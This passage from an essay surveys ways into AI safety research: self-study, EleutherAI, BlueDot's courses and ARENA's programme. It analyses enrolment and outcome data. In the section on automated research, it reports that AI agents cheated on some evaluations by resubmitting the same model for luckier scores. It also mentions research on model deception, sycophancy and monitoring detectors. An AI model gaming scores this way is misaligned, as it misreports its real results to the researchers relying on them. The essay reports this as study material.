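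*I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes a much longer attempt. The author, who lived in southern Japan and had a bachelor's degree in computer science, spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher. The researcher Paul Christiano funded nine months of this, but two other funders then turned the author down. Months of self-study didn't make up for gaps in mathematics, machine learning and research experience. The author rarely met other researchers and couldn't move to a research hub for family reasons. The author also had a place at AI Safety Camp in Toronto but couldn't take it because they couldn't find money for living expenses.

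At first the author thought the biggest mistake had been trying to produce results before learning enough machine learning. This seems to contradict Nanda's advice to start research within a month. But nine months later, the author wrote that doing projects might have been fine, and that the problem was jumping between areas and starting from scratch each time. A mentor with time for a weekly video call might have noticed this in 2016. The author wanted a mentor but didn't know how to find one.

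*Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes about seven months spent applying for jobs and fellowships in 2025, and concludes that beginners had almost no chance of getting "entry-level" jobs. It recommends offering free help to existing projects instead. This can work, as when one commenter handed over a whole organisation, which runs a set of AI safety websites, to a volunteer who had been helping competently for a while. But that job supported the field and wasn't research, and the post says its advice is for people with enough savings. Another commenter suggested having money for at least six months longer than planned. People with children or student debt objected that they couldn't work for nothing, though some managed part-time projects alongside a job.

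Unpaid work is therefore open to people without credentials, but many people can't afford to do it. A reader of Nanda's guide who was busy with children wrote that they probably wouldn't apply to MATS but would keep learning online. In *Research without permission*, a mother in her thirties describes coming to AI after postpartum depression and the collapse of her career, with no PhD or research job. Open materials reach people unlike the typical alignment researcher, but we can't tell from these accounts how many of them end up doing research.

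The best evidence that newcomers can do good research comes from people who later got a mentor. In his 2025 call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda asks people to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They can study for as long as they like beforehand, and he judges the work instead of their credentials. In an earlier round, five of his eight scholars had minimal prior experience of interpretability. Some of them may have been strong researchers in another subject, since his past scholars include professors. They also had 12 weeks of supervision, so their papers can't show what they would have achieved alone. *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* similarly describes making many mistakes at first and finding suitable work after a period at MATS.

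Nanda explains in his guide why a programme can matter even to someone who has taught themselves well. He says references are mostly useless unless they come from people the employer knows and trusts, and MATS mentors often know the people who are hiring. He also warns that most companies expect much stronger engineering skills than his curriculum provides, although it prepares people for independent research and often for academic labs.

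### Survivorship bias

Public accounts of self-study are prone to survivorship bias, because people who succeed have a reason to write about it, while those who stop usually don't. Suppose 1,000 people try to teach themselves alignment and 20 become researchers. If half of those 20 write a post, and one in a hundred of the other 980 does, a reader will find about ten success stories and ten accounts from people who stopped. The chances of success will look even, although only one person in fifty succeeded.

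Some accounts appear before there is any outcome to report. *An outsider's roadmap into AI safety research* (2025), for example, appeared one month after its author decided to change career. Such advice can be accurate about where to find materials, but its author can't yet know whether the plan works.

Even the published failures come from unusually persistent people. The learner in Japan had nine months of funding. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* is by someone who had a first-class degree from Oxford, five years' experience as a software developer and a master's degree taken for the switch, and who had taught themselves statistics, calculus and machine learning. They applied for jobs in AI policy, not research, and got no interviews. Someone who gives up on the first ARENA notebook after a weekend is much less likely to write a post about it.

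Successful people may also have had opportunities that no longer exist. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he owed his rapid rise mostly to luck, because he joined interpretability when the field was tiny and growing fast. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, says it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. A newcomer who did what Nanda did would now face far more competition.

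The postmortem's author tells readers to look for a good survey of people who have tried to switch, rather than rely on single stories. Such a survey would be hard to do for self-study because nobody has a list of everyone who opened a free exercise. Publishers could ask users for an email address at the start and write to them a year later, but the people who had stopped would be the least likely to reply. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* finds that none of 17 programmes has published a comparison group, but these programmes could still produce one because they keep the scores and contact details of people they reject.

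### EleutherAI

The strongest case for open participation is EleutherAI, a volunteer group that started in July 2020 to build a public version of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. The group worked on a Discord chat server that anyone could join. According to its members' own account, *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), most early participants were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields.

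Someone with an idea usually ran the first experiments alone, then recruited volunteers on the server. Once the project had a clear scope, they could ask for shared computing power and a dedicated channel. Nearly all discussion was public and written, so newcomers could read how a project had developed, and people in different time zones could take part. Members could ask questions or fix a small problem before committing to anything larger. This gave them some of what someone studying a curriculum alone lacks, such as colleagues and a real task.

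The volunteers released GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022, when it was the largest publicly available English language model. They also built the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, and language-model testing software that many other groups adopted. Phang and colleagues say they saw people with little computer science and no research experience become core contributors or lead projects within weeks. They call this evidence anecdotal and don't say how many people did so.

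They credit the group's openness for its success, but the group also had good timing, donated computing power and a goal that attracted publicity. Two similar groups, BigScience and LAION, also released models or tools but did much of their work in private channels, so fully public discussion can't have been essential. Openness also had drawbacks. Volunteers lost interest or delivered late, and outsiders could publish ideas they had seen on the server without giving credit.

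EleutherAI is stronger evidence that open materials can bring people into machine learning than into alignment. Alignment was one of its concerns from the beginning, and members ran reading groups for beginners and wrote blog posts about it. But its best-known projects were language models and tools for building or testing them, and its interpretability work was still unpublished in 2022. Some participants must have moved from one kind of work to the other, but Phang and colleagues don't count them.

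It is hard to tell how much of this openness has lasted. Nanda's 2025 guide still lists EleutherAI's Discord server as a place to meet people interested in interpretability, and the group's website features a long review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The server and the review are useful to newcomers, but neither shows that unknown volunteers still join projects and become authors as they did in 2020.

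### What AI agents change

AI agents have made it much easier for one person to run experiments. In his September 2025 guide, Nanda says that the MATS scholars he had six months earlier were strikingly better than those he had a year earlier, and he largely credits better language models. One scholar took a day to build an agent that looks for differences between two models. Agents have improved a lot since then, so a self-taught researcher can now try ideas that would once have needed several programmers.

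But AI agents can also do much of what newcomers used to do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five agents one problem at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a small public model, and shared their results. In up to 48 hours, a team typically tested around 150 methods, which would take a person five months at one a day.

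Chen and colleagues scored a method on each test by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

If a model was honest 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the test scores, so a method scored zero overall if any one test showed no improvement. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities also scored zero.

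For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours designing a method. They covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their designs, while the agents' result was the best of many attempts and therefore partly due to luck. On three of the seven problems, no human design both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero, which a few rounds of revision might have changed. These advantages less easily explain why agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

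This matters for newcomers because the agents' task closely resembles a typical first project: take a known method, adapt it to a small model and measure the result. Such a project still teaches the learner something, but if an agent can produce many of them in a weekend, it is less useful to other researchers and probably weaker evidence of ability. Independent researchers already had trouble keeping up with large labs. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* warns that a group at Google or OpenAI can make a project outdated within weeks, and recommends small questions.

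Chen and colleagues published their code, so a newcomer can use the same tools. They put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus processor rental. That is cheap for a company but a lot for a student, and much more than Nanda's beginner exercises cost.

The newcomer would also have to notice when an agent's result is wrong. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating with 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a luckier score. A beginner might mistake the lucky score for a discovery. In *The Field at a Glance* (2026), a newcomer to interpretability who had several Yale professors to talk to complains of incorrect conclusions and impressive-looking tests, and describes traps that can waste hundreds of hours.

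Agents are less reliable where no test can settle whether an answer is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research is like this, so automated work could contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. People who can judge research are therefore still needed, but beginners find this judgment hardest to learn alone. Agents are taking over writing and running experiments, the parts of research that a self-taught person could learn fastest. Nanda says that people can learn these skills with feedback in minutes or hours, while learning to choose good research questions takes months.

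One hope is that people from other backgrounds will have ideas that agents don't. The agents' ideas did tend to be similar, and 98% of their methods against sycophancy used the same basic approach. But when an AI judge scored novelty on two of the problems, the experienced researchers' ideas scored 36 and 41, while the agents' winning methods scored slightly higher, at 39 and 42. Agents told to be original scored 64 and 66. All the researchers had already published on the problems, so they may have shared the field's habits, and Chen and colleagues didn't test people from outside the field.

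Outsiders may contribute more by finding new problems. The agents could work only on failures that someone had already learned to measure, and Chen and colleagues expect people to choose or build the tests. A nurse might notice that a model reassures patients who are playing down their symptoms, and collect realistic cases to test for it. She could do this without years of studying machine learning, but she would need to persuade a researcher to use the test.

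## BlueDot's alignment course: a public reading list with discussion groups

BlueDot's alignment course adds a small group, a fixed meeting time and a facilitator to a public reading list. It provides company and a schedule more than mentoring. The learner in Japan who gave up on alignment after four years never found anyone for a weekly video call. BlueDot has since arranged such calls for thousands of people.

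### From a reading group to a course

The course grew out of a reading group on AI safety papers in Cambridge. Newcomers often came once, couldn't follow the discussion and didn't return, while regular members had to keep explaining the same basics. Dewi Erwan, now BlueDot's chief executive, worked with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, on a curriculum that would prepare people for the group. During the pandemic Erwan opened applications online, and 230 people from around the world applied.

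Until then, the usual advice to newcomers was to talk to researchers or to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work. But a beginner can't easily tell which posts matter, and many people are too shy to ask a stranger for an hour of their time. Some people in the field still thought a course was unnecessary, because anyone serious could work through the sources alone, as they had. They may have been right that such people make good researchers, but they weren't hearing from those who had got lost in the archive and left.

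In the early 2022 version, participants joined groups of four to six people with similar knowledge of machine learning and AI safety. Each group met with its facilitator for 90 minutes a week. The first half of the eight-week course covered reasons to worry about advanced AI, and most of the second half covered proposed technical solutions. Participants then had several weeks for a project of their own.

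The fifth week, for example, covered how people can train an AI on tasks too complex for them to judge. One approach is to split the task into parts they can judge. Participants read about a model that OpenAI trained to summarise books by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries, so a person could check each step without reading the whole book. They also read a proposal to have two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. The core readings took about two hours, and participants also chose one of two exercises. Ngo's curriculum was public, so someone studying alone could do everything except the discussion.

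The 2026 version takes 30 hours, over either six weeks or six days, according to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*. For each unit, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then meet about eight others on Zoom for two hours. The course is free, and groups meet at various times to suit different time zones. The project is now a separate 30-hour "sprint" with weekly help from an expert, according to BlueDot Impact.

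In 2022 the organisers struggled to find enough facilitators and sent last-minute messages to people they knew. BlueDot later hired "teaching fellows", who work at least half-time and lead five to ten groups each. With eight learners in a group, one fellow can teach 40 to 80 people, so a course for 10,000 would need 125 to 250 fellows. That is far fewer than the 1,000 volunteers needed at Code in Place's ratio, but BlueDot has to pay its fellows.

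### The 2022 course two years later

The organisers received 450 applications for the early 2022 course and made 342 offers. BlueDot later estimated from the application forms that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 it searched for all 342 online and sent out a survey, and counted 123 (36%) working on AI safety roughly full-time.

Of the 105 people added, 20 had expressed no interest in a career in AI safety when they applied, and had either planned to do something else or made no plans. The other 85 already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative ideas about how to start. BlueDot says the course helped these 85 find useful roles sooner and do better in them.

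The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 people. That is £1,430 for each of the 105 people added, and £7,500 for each of the 20 who BlueDot thinks probably wouldn't have entered the field without it. Even the higher figure is small compared with BlueDot's current career-change grants, listed at $20,000 to $200,000. However, neither figure includes the participants' time. At five hours a week for eight weeks, 342 people would have spent almost 14,000 hours on the course.

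The cost per entrant depends almost entirely on how many people would have entered the field anyway, which BlueDot had to guess. It wrote in one place that "most of the 20" would otherwise be doing something else, and in another that all 20 would. It may also have underestimated the course's effect on the other 85, since plans to enter a new field often fail and some of these people might have given up without a discussion group. The table shows the cost under several assumptions, and its figures of 15 people and a quarter of the 85 are only illustrations.

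| People who wouldn't have entered without the course | Number | Cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone added | 105 | £1,430 |
| The 20 without plans and a quarter of the 85 with plans | 41 | £3,700 |
| The 20 without plans | 20 | £7,500 |
| 15 of the 20 without plans | 15 | £10,000 |

A participant's plans in January 2022 are a poor guide to what they would have done by 2024 without the course. ChatGPT came out in between, and many people who had never thought about AI safety became interested in it. By the headcount quoted earlier, the field grew from about 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. A participant who meant to become a data scientist might have switched to AI safety anyway, and the 85 who already wanted to work on it had many more jobs to apply for.

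The same headcount provides a rough check on BlueDot's total. The 105 people added would make up 15% of the field's growth over those three years. Either a single run of one course was a remarkably common way into the field, or BlueDot counted jobs that the headcount left out. BlueDot included any work motivated by AI safety, such as policy, so the 123 are certainly not all alignment researchers.

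BlueDot also evaluated its own course, partly from what alumni told it. People who liked the course were probably more likely to answer the survey, and alumni may find it hard to say what they would have done without it. BlueDot calls the 123 people graduates, but we don't know how much of the course they took, because in 2022 BlueDot had no reliable record of who attended or did the readings.

A comparison group would have helped with most of these problems. BlueDot could have searched online for the 108 rejected applicants in the same way. If 15% of them had turned out to be working on AI safety by 2024, the difference of 21 percentage points would be a reasonable upper limit on the course's effect, because the people with offers presumably had stronger applications. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024), who worked at BlueDot, looked up a few rejected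 applicants to a later course. He found some who seemed to be trying seriously to get into AI safety, or who had already succeeded. He took this as a sign that the course had turned away good people, but it also shows that some people get into AI safety without the course.

BlueDot's more recent claims are harder to assess. In November 2026, it said on its website that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but didn't define an impactful role or explain how it counted them. A quarter of its 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, yet BlueDot says elsewhere that "100s" of the people it has trained now work on making AI go well. In an October interview published by BlueDot Impact, Erwan estimated that two to three thousand people in total work on this full-time. The 25% might refer only to recent groups, or include jobs outside AI safety. The 2022 follow-up is better evidence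 because BlueDot at least recorded what people were doing at the start.

### Attendance and projects in 2024

By 2024 BlueDot was recording attendance. Jones (2024) compares two runs of the alignment course in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* and gives the share of participants who submitted a project in an earlier run.

| Start of course | Attended session 8 | Submitted a project | Submitted projects rated high-quality | Participants with a high-quality project |
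|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | – | 17% | – | – |
| March 2024 | 71% | 36% | 42% | 15% |
| June 2024 | 67% | 50% | 56% | 28% |

Seven in ten is a high turnout for the eighth session of a free online course, though BlueDot had selected these participants from applicants. Attendance was less consistent across the whole course, and only about 30% of the March participants missed no more than one session. The 30% figure understates participation, because BlueDot recorded an absence even when someone made up the session with another group. Jones suspects that attendance fell in June because the course was a week longer.

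Submitting a project takes more effort than attending a call, and it's closer to what the field needs. BlueDot rates a project as high-quality only if it is new, clearly written, relevant to AI safety and likely to be useful to others. The share of participants who produced one nearly doubled between March and June. BlueDot had made several changes to the project phase:

- Participants stayed in the same group instead of moving to a new one.
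- They got a template for the proposal and another for the write-up.
- They set goals and reported on their progress at regular check-ins.
- They had to give each other feedback.
- They could look at some of the best earlier projects.

Jones thinks these changes raised attendance in the project phase but isn't sure. BlueDot made them all at once and for everyone, so nobody can tell whether the templates mattered more than the stable groups, or whether any of the changes mattered. The participants may also have been different, because BlueDot had rewritten the application form partway through the March admissions round and advertised the June course with new material on more websites. The ratings are also hard to compare because BlueDot formally recruited project judges for the first time in June, and new judges might be more generous, although that couldn't explain why more people submitted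 something.

The earlier rise, from 17% to 36%, is also hard to explain. BlueDot Impact described the February 2023 project phase as "totally unstructured and not helpful" and redesigned the whole course afterwards.

BlueDot runs many groups at once, so it could test which changes work by giving the templates or the check-ins to a random half of them. Detecting a rise from 36% to 50% would take about 190 people in each half, and somewhat more if whole groups were randomised together. This trial would be much more feasible than one designed to detect a small effect on MOOC completion, and BlueDot says it trained 3,500 people across its courses in 2024.

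Participants often mentioned accountability. In their feedback on the June course, they said the discussions gave them a reason to do the readings, helped them understand the material and let them meet people. Many said accountability was the main benefit of the project sessions, including having to set a weekly goal. People who had dropped out were probably less likely to give feedback, so the responses may not show whether the same pressure drove them away. Still, the responses are consistent with the evidence from Code in Place and Ecuador, where learners did better when another person would notice if they fell behind.

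It seems to matter that the meetings are part of the course, since few people signed up for BlueDot's optional sessions where participants could work alongside each other. Depending on a group also has a drawback. When several members stop coming, too few remain for a discussion, so BlueDot breaks up the group and moves the rest elsewhere. Some participants and facilitators found this frustrating, and it can leave a reliable learner with a meeting time that doesn't suit them.

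The groups were less helpful with the research. Some participants got little from each other's feedback because they were working on different topics, and people who ran into technical problems wanted more expert guidance. Jones judged that participants learned the main techniques very well, but that most improved only from "poor" to "okay" at telling good research ideas from bad ones.

### Who took part

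BlueDot's published accounts of these courses don't give participants' gender or ethnicity, so they can't show whether the groups were more varied than the field. Jones gives some information about the occupations and countries of participants in the March 2024 course, and about how they heard of it.

Professionals were the most reliable, attending 7.6 sessions on average and missing 1.8. Undergraduates attended 5.9 and missed 3.2, and a few carefully chosen high-school students were less reliable still. Jones suggests that people with ordinary jobs have steadier schedules than students. This is encouraging for career-changers, who might seem to have less time. PhD students were the most likely to produce a high-quality project (27%), and postdocs and professors were the least likely (6%).

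Strong participants were more likely than others to come from richer countries. Jones defined a strong participant as someone who had an outstanding application, produced a high-quality project or received a facilitator's recommendation. Of the strong participants whose country was known, 94% came from countries with an average income above $20,000 per person, compared with 81% of the others. Jones wondered whether people in richer countries had better schooling, more free time or more reliable internet connections. BlueDot offered small grants for project costs and better audio equipment, but the project grants didn't pay for people's time. It decided not to consider country in admissions, partly because doing so seemed unfair.

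About 60% of the people BlueDot accepted came through a recommendation. A fifth had heard of the course through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long promoted AI safety. Another 15% came from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that grew out of the same movement. BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants from the LessWrong forum and 58% of those from 80,000 Hours, but only 15% of those from the YouTube channel Rational Animations and 14% of those from LinkedIn advertisements.

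Jones's explanation is that people from LessWrong and 80,000 Hours are more likely to share BlueDot's view of the problem and to have thought about how they could help. Both are reasonable things to look for, but people also pick them up by spending time in the same communities. The few accepted applicants from Rational Animations were the most likely of any group to attend nearly every session (45%), and only 9% dropped out. They may be the most encouraging group for anyone hoping to widen the field, since a popular video can reach people who have never heard of LessWrong.

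In March, a third of the people accepted through LinkedIn advertisements dropped out, and none produced a high-quality project. In June, BlueDot used new advertisements and accepted about a third of LinkedIn applicants, more than double the earlier rate. Each accepted applicant cost £228 in advertising. The 2022 course cost £440 per student, so advertising would add about half to that, which isn't prohibitive if the advertisements reach people who wouldn't otherwise have heard of alignment. Reddit advertisements cost £1,575 per application, and BlueDot accepted none of the applicants.

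### Who gets a place in 2026

BlueDot still publishes its materials for free, but places in its groups have become harder to get. In 2022 the organisers rejected 24% of applicants. In April 2026 BlueDot Impact reported that it rejected more than half of applicants to AGI Strategy, the course most people take first, and about 75% of applicants to its course on governing the most advanced AI. It said most applicants rejected from the governance course had chosen the wrong course rather than being bad candidates. Some, for example, wanted help with corporate compliance.

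In *AGI Strategy*, BlueDot Impact answers a question about background with "We don't care about your CV" and mentions teachers, lawyers and community organisers among recent participants. BlueDot says it has rejected people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications. It prefers people who are already active, such as by writing, building things, going to events or talking to people in the field, and it asks applicants whether they will act on the course within six months.

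These criteria help people without impressive credentials but disadvantage those without time or contacts. A nurse who works nights in a town with no AI safety events may be as serious as a student in London who goes to one every week, but she has less to put on the form. Jones also proposed using the quality of applicants' writing to decide borderline cases, which could count against people whose first language isn't English.

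The technical course is for a narrower audience of researchers, engineers and "high-potential people early in their careers", whom BlueDot describes as studying at a top university or recently graduated. BlueDot encourages people who don't quite fit to apply anyway, and says that a free two-hour course provides enough technical background. It also looks for "high-potential" participants during the course and introduces them to employers and fellowships, but people who study the same readings alone don't get these introductions.

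The choice of subject also affects who applies. BlueDot tells people interested in biased hiring software or measures of fairness to take an AI ethics course elsewhere. People who come to AI through concern about discrimination therefore have less reason to apply, though they may bring some of the perspectives that safety research lacks.

BlueDot's newer programmes give more support to fewer people. *Can you teach context?*, a post from September 2026, describes an experiment in helping people understand AI safety and decide how to contribute. According to BlueDot Impact's *Context Week*, 24 people, some of them already in the field, spent four days together in Berkeley. They read primary sources, debated assigned positions, and wrote memos about their career options. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* advertises an eight-week fellowship in San Francisco in early 2027, with flights, housing and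 food covered. This would have helped the learner in Japan with living expenses, but not with family commitments.

### Exceptional people or more people

Another September post, *What we're building at BlueDot*, is subtitled "The most important problems still need owners", and BlueDot Impact's *About us* describes its strategy as making sure that these problems have capable owners. By early 2024, BlueDot already hoped to attract "the most motivated, thoughtful and action-driven people in the world". But when it launched in 2022, it gave its purpose as increasing the number of people working on pressing problems, and it still wants the field to reach 100,000 people by 2030.

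Courses have good reasons to concentrate on a few people. Each participant takes up a facilitator's time, and one unreliable member makes the discussion worse for the others. If a small number of researchers and founders produce most of a field's achievements, finding one of them may be worth more than training a hundred average contributors. When BlueDot Impact began looking for people to start new organisations, it chose experienced founders over junior candidates, reasoning that "the best predictor of future success is past success". Its introductory course had already attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million.

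Looking for exceptional people can also bring in outsiders. According to MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, a fellowship project with Erwan could involve persuading elite military units or winners of mathematics olympiads to work on AI safety. Most of those who switched would probably not have entered the field otherwise. They would bring different experience, but they would come from already highly selected groups.

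The case for breadth starts with the fact that promise is hard to recognise in advance. In the March 2024 course, 14% of the participants with the best applications produced a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the rest. Those with the best applications were no more likely to attend regularly. Facilitators did recommend them more often (11% against 5%), so the applications had some predictive value. As with the coding test at MATS, the figures cover only people who got in, so they may understate how useful the applications were. Jones suggests that the best applicants were keener but also busier, and that some already did similar work in their jobs.

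If BlueDot can't tell which of its accepted applicants will do well, raising the bar will exclude some people who would have done well. BlueDot staff have debated whether to admit every good applicant or only good applicants. Until 2024, they had little choice because there were too few facilitators. Now that it has teaching fellows, BlueDot can choose, and judging by its rejection rates, it seems to have moved towards admitting only people it is confident about.

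BlueDot now asks applicants for a specific reason to take the course and a willingness to act within six months, which may reduce the number of people who enter the field only because of the course. The 20 people whom BlueDot believes it brought into the field in 2022 had no plans to work on AI safety when they applied. BlueDot might now reject some of them, while many of the 85 who already had plans would get in. Selecting people who are already active will probably raise the share of graduates who find jobs in AI safety, even if the course changes fewer careers. BlueDot can reply that helping a strong researcher start two years earlier is also valuable, and that its free two-hour course serves people who aren't ready. But that course is self-paced and has no discussion group, which participants valued for accountability.

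Newcomers may also ask questions that others overlook. In a project from BlueDot's January 2026 sprint, Ivan Wiryadi tested detectors that other researchers had trained to recognise high-stakes conversations from a model's internal activations. He translated the test conversations into Indonesian, which was absent from the training data. On one model, the chance that the detector would rank a high-stakes conversation above an ordinary one fell only from 90.5% to 89.6%. The result is modest but useful for anyone who wants to monitor AI systems outside the English-speaking world, and researchers in a field based mostly in North America and Europe are less likely to think of checking it.

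Local groups can also teach BlueDot's curricula. By early 2024 BlueDot estimated that more than 100 were using them, without much encouragement. It has since given small grants to some local organisers, including $4,200 for facilitators to run its project sprint in Buenos Aires. AI Safety Poland received $4,800 for meetups around the country, which have attracted hundreds of people. BlueDot says that dozens of people referred by the group have taken one of its courses. If "dozens" means at least 24, the grant came to no more than $200 for each of them, less than an accepted applicant from LinkedIn cost in 2024. Some would no doubt have found BlueDot anyway, but a local organiser can also reach people who would never have searched for an alignment course.

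## ARENA and TARA: the same exercises alone, on Saturdays and full-time

BlueDot's participants mostly read and talk, but anyone who wants to run experiments on AI models also needs to program. Many newcomers learn how from the free exercises ARENA publishes online. ARENA also teaches the exercises full-time in London. A separate programme, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), teaches most of them on Saturdays in Asia-Pacific cities, for people who can't leave a job or family to go abroad.

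People in all three settings use nearly the same material, so differences in how far they get should come mainly from whether they study with others, their schedule and the teaching. Selection can also contribute, because ARENA and TARA both choose whom to admit.

### What the exercises involve

O'Rourke and McDougall, who ran ARENA's second round in 2023, say the curriculum began as a mixture of two earlier courses, one by the researcher Jacob Hilton and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. By August 2026 it had five chapters, all free online, according to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026). Learners start with the basics of neural networks, then build a language model and study what happens inside it. Another chapter covers reinforcement learning (training by reward), including the methods companies use to make chatbots follow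 human preferences. The others cover evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and alignment science.

One exercise in the interpretability chapter is to find "induction heads". A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention heads let it draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated text. If "Vernon" followed "Mount" early in a document, then when "Mount" appears again, the head draws on the earlier "Vernon" and makes the model more likely to predict it again.

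To find these heads, a learner can generate 50 random tokens and repeat them, so that positions 51 to 100 copy positions 1 to 50. No model can predict the first half, but a model with induction heads does much better in the second. Position 53 repeats position 3, for example, so an induction head at position 53 should attend to position 4, which holds the token that came next the first time. That is 49 positions back, and the distance is the same throughout the second half. The learner writes code that records each head's attention, measures how much of it falls exactly 49 positions back, and lists the heads with high scores. Switching those heads off should make the model worse at predicting the repeated half.

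The program is short but easy to get wrong. A learner who counts back 50 positions instead of 49 will pick out heads that look at the earlier copy of the same token. Those heads do a different job, but the result will still look like a discovery. *Find the induction heads in GPT-2* describes a version of this exercise that took about eight hours, most of them spent on ARENA's explanations.

Other exercises take longer, such as writing the language model GPT-2 from scratch. *Build GPT2*, an event for people who wanted to do this together, ran from ten in the morning until dinner at half past six, with homework beforehand. Many of ARENA's notebooks contain more than anyone can finish in a day, even in London. In the 2026 summer round, some participants said they and others had got only about halfway through the interpretability material.

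The exercises are demanding, but they leave out some of the hardest parts of research. *How ARENA course material gets made* describes how the writer reproduces a paper's main results, then divides the work into exercises that each test one idea. Someone else has already chosen the question, ordered the steps and checked that the method works. This makes the material much easier to study without an expert, but gives learners little practice in doing those things themselves.

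### Five weeks in London

ARENA's eighth round, ARENA 8.0, ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026 at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office shared by researchers and several fellowships. ARENA received 571 applications, tested applicants' programming and interviewed some of them. Of the 27 people who started, 26 finished. Twelve of the 26 had a doctorate or were working on one, and seven were women.

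ARENA reports making 30 offers in one place and selecting 35 people in another. The second figure fits the intake better, because ARENA says eight of the 35 couldn't come, which leaves 27. Perhaps ARENA first made 30 offers and then gave places to five more people when others dropped out, but it doesn't explain the difference. Either way, it accepted about one applicant in 16 to 19.

A typical day began with a lecture at ten. Participants then worked through the exercises in pairs and could call over a teaching assistant when they got stuck. Guest researchers gave talks in the evenings. In the last week participants did a small project of their own and got careers advice. ARENA housed them in one building, and they ate lunch and dinner with people from the rest of the office. Many said they learned most about the field at these meals.

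Participants estimated that learning the material equally well alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average. ARENA compares this with its five-week course, but the 9.6 weeks is the sum of their estimates for the four taught weeks and leaves out the project week. By these estimates, they learned about 2.4 times as fast as they would have alone. They thought reinforcement learning would have taken longest (3.3 weeks) and evaluations shortest (1.3 weeks). In the three previous rounds, the totals were between 9.3 and 10.8 weeks.

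If these are full-time weeks of about 30 hours, 9.6 weeks comes to nearly 290 hours, which would take someone with ten free hours a week almost seven months. The estimate also assumes that the person keeps going, and participants doubted that they would have. One wrote that the main benefit wasn't speed but that ARENA "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Another didn't think they would have learned even a tenth of the material alone. The participants had just enjoyed five weeks in good company, so they may have underestimated what they could do alone. But they were some of the strongest of 571 applicants, and less experienced people would presumably find it harder to keep going alone.

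ARENA measured learning by asking participants to rate themselves out of ten before and after the course. Their average rating rose from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations. These ratings are hard to interpret. This was ARENA's most academically senior group so far, yet its members initially rated themselves lower than the previous group had. ARENA thinks the newcomers with doctorates were more aware of what they didn't know. That is plausible, but it means a low rating can reflect modesty as much as ignorance. A short programming test before and after the course would be more informative.

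Job offers are no better a measure of what the course achieved. Six participants finished with a full-time AI safety job due to start within four months, but all six had the offer before the course began. Two others were in hiring processes that began because they were at ARENA. In early 2025, eight participants in ARENA 5.0 finished with offers, and ARENA says most of them had arrived with one.

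### Credentials from round to round

The table compares ARENA's last four rounds.

| Round | Applications | Participants | With or pursuing a doctorate | More than a year as a software engineer | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 (April–May 2025) | about 350 | 28 | 11 (39%) | 5 | – |
| 6.0 (September–October 2025) | about 280 | 27 | 7 (26%) | 6 | 6 (22%) |
| 7.0 (January–February 2026) | about 370 | 29 | 7 (24%) | 7 | 10 (34%) |
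| 8.0 (May–June 2026) | 571 | 26 | 12 (46%) | 4 | 7 (27%) |

The share with doctoral training nearly doubled between the last two rounds, but it had been almost as high in early 2025. The groups are so small that these differences come down to five or six people, so the table doesn't show a steady rise. The change is clearer over a longer period. O'Rourke and McDougall wrote in 2023 that many of their participants were undergraduates. In 2026, only two of the 26 people in ARENA 8.0 were full-time undergraduate or master's students when they joined.

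Part of this was deliberate. For the fifth round, ARENA chose more experienced people because they could contribute sooner. It also favours applicants who can show substantial engagement with AI safety, and advertises mainly where such people will see it, such as on the 80,000 Hours job board. ARENA describes itself as "not a true entry-level AI safety programme". Applications rose by more than half between the seventh and eighth rounds while the number of places hardly changed, so ARENA could be even more selective.

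Eight of the 26 people in ARENA 8.0 were already doing AI safety work or a fellowship when they arrived, compared with three of 29 in the previous round. The course may have made those eight better researchers, but it didn't bring them into the field. However, people with doctorates can still broaden the field. Participants in the eighth round included people trained in epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, who would help make it more multidisciplinary. The sixth round had more undergraduates and a wider range of ages, from 18 to 53, and ARENA reports that both the youngest and the oldest participant rated the course highly.

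Women made up 23 of the 82 participants in ARENA's last three rounds, or 28%. That is close to their share of the people who met the mentors' standard in MATS's latest round. ARENA doesn't publish how many women applied, so outsiders can't tell whether its tests and interviews change the proportion of women.

### Skill or signal

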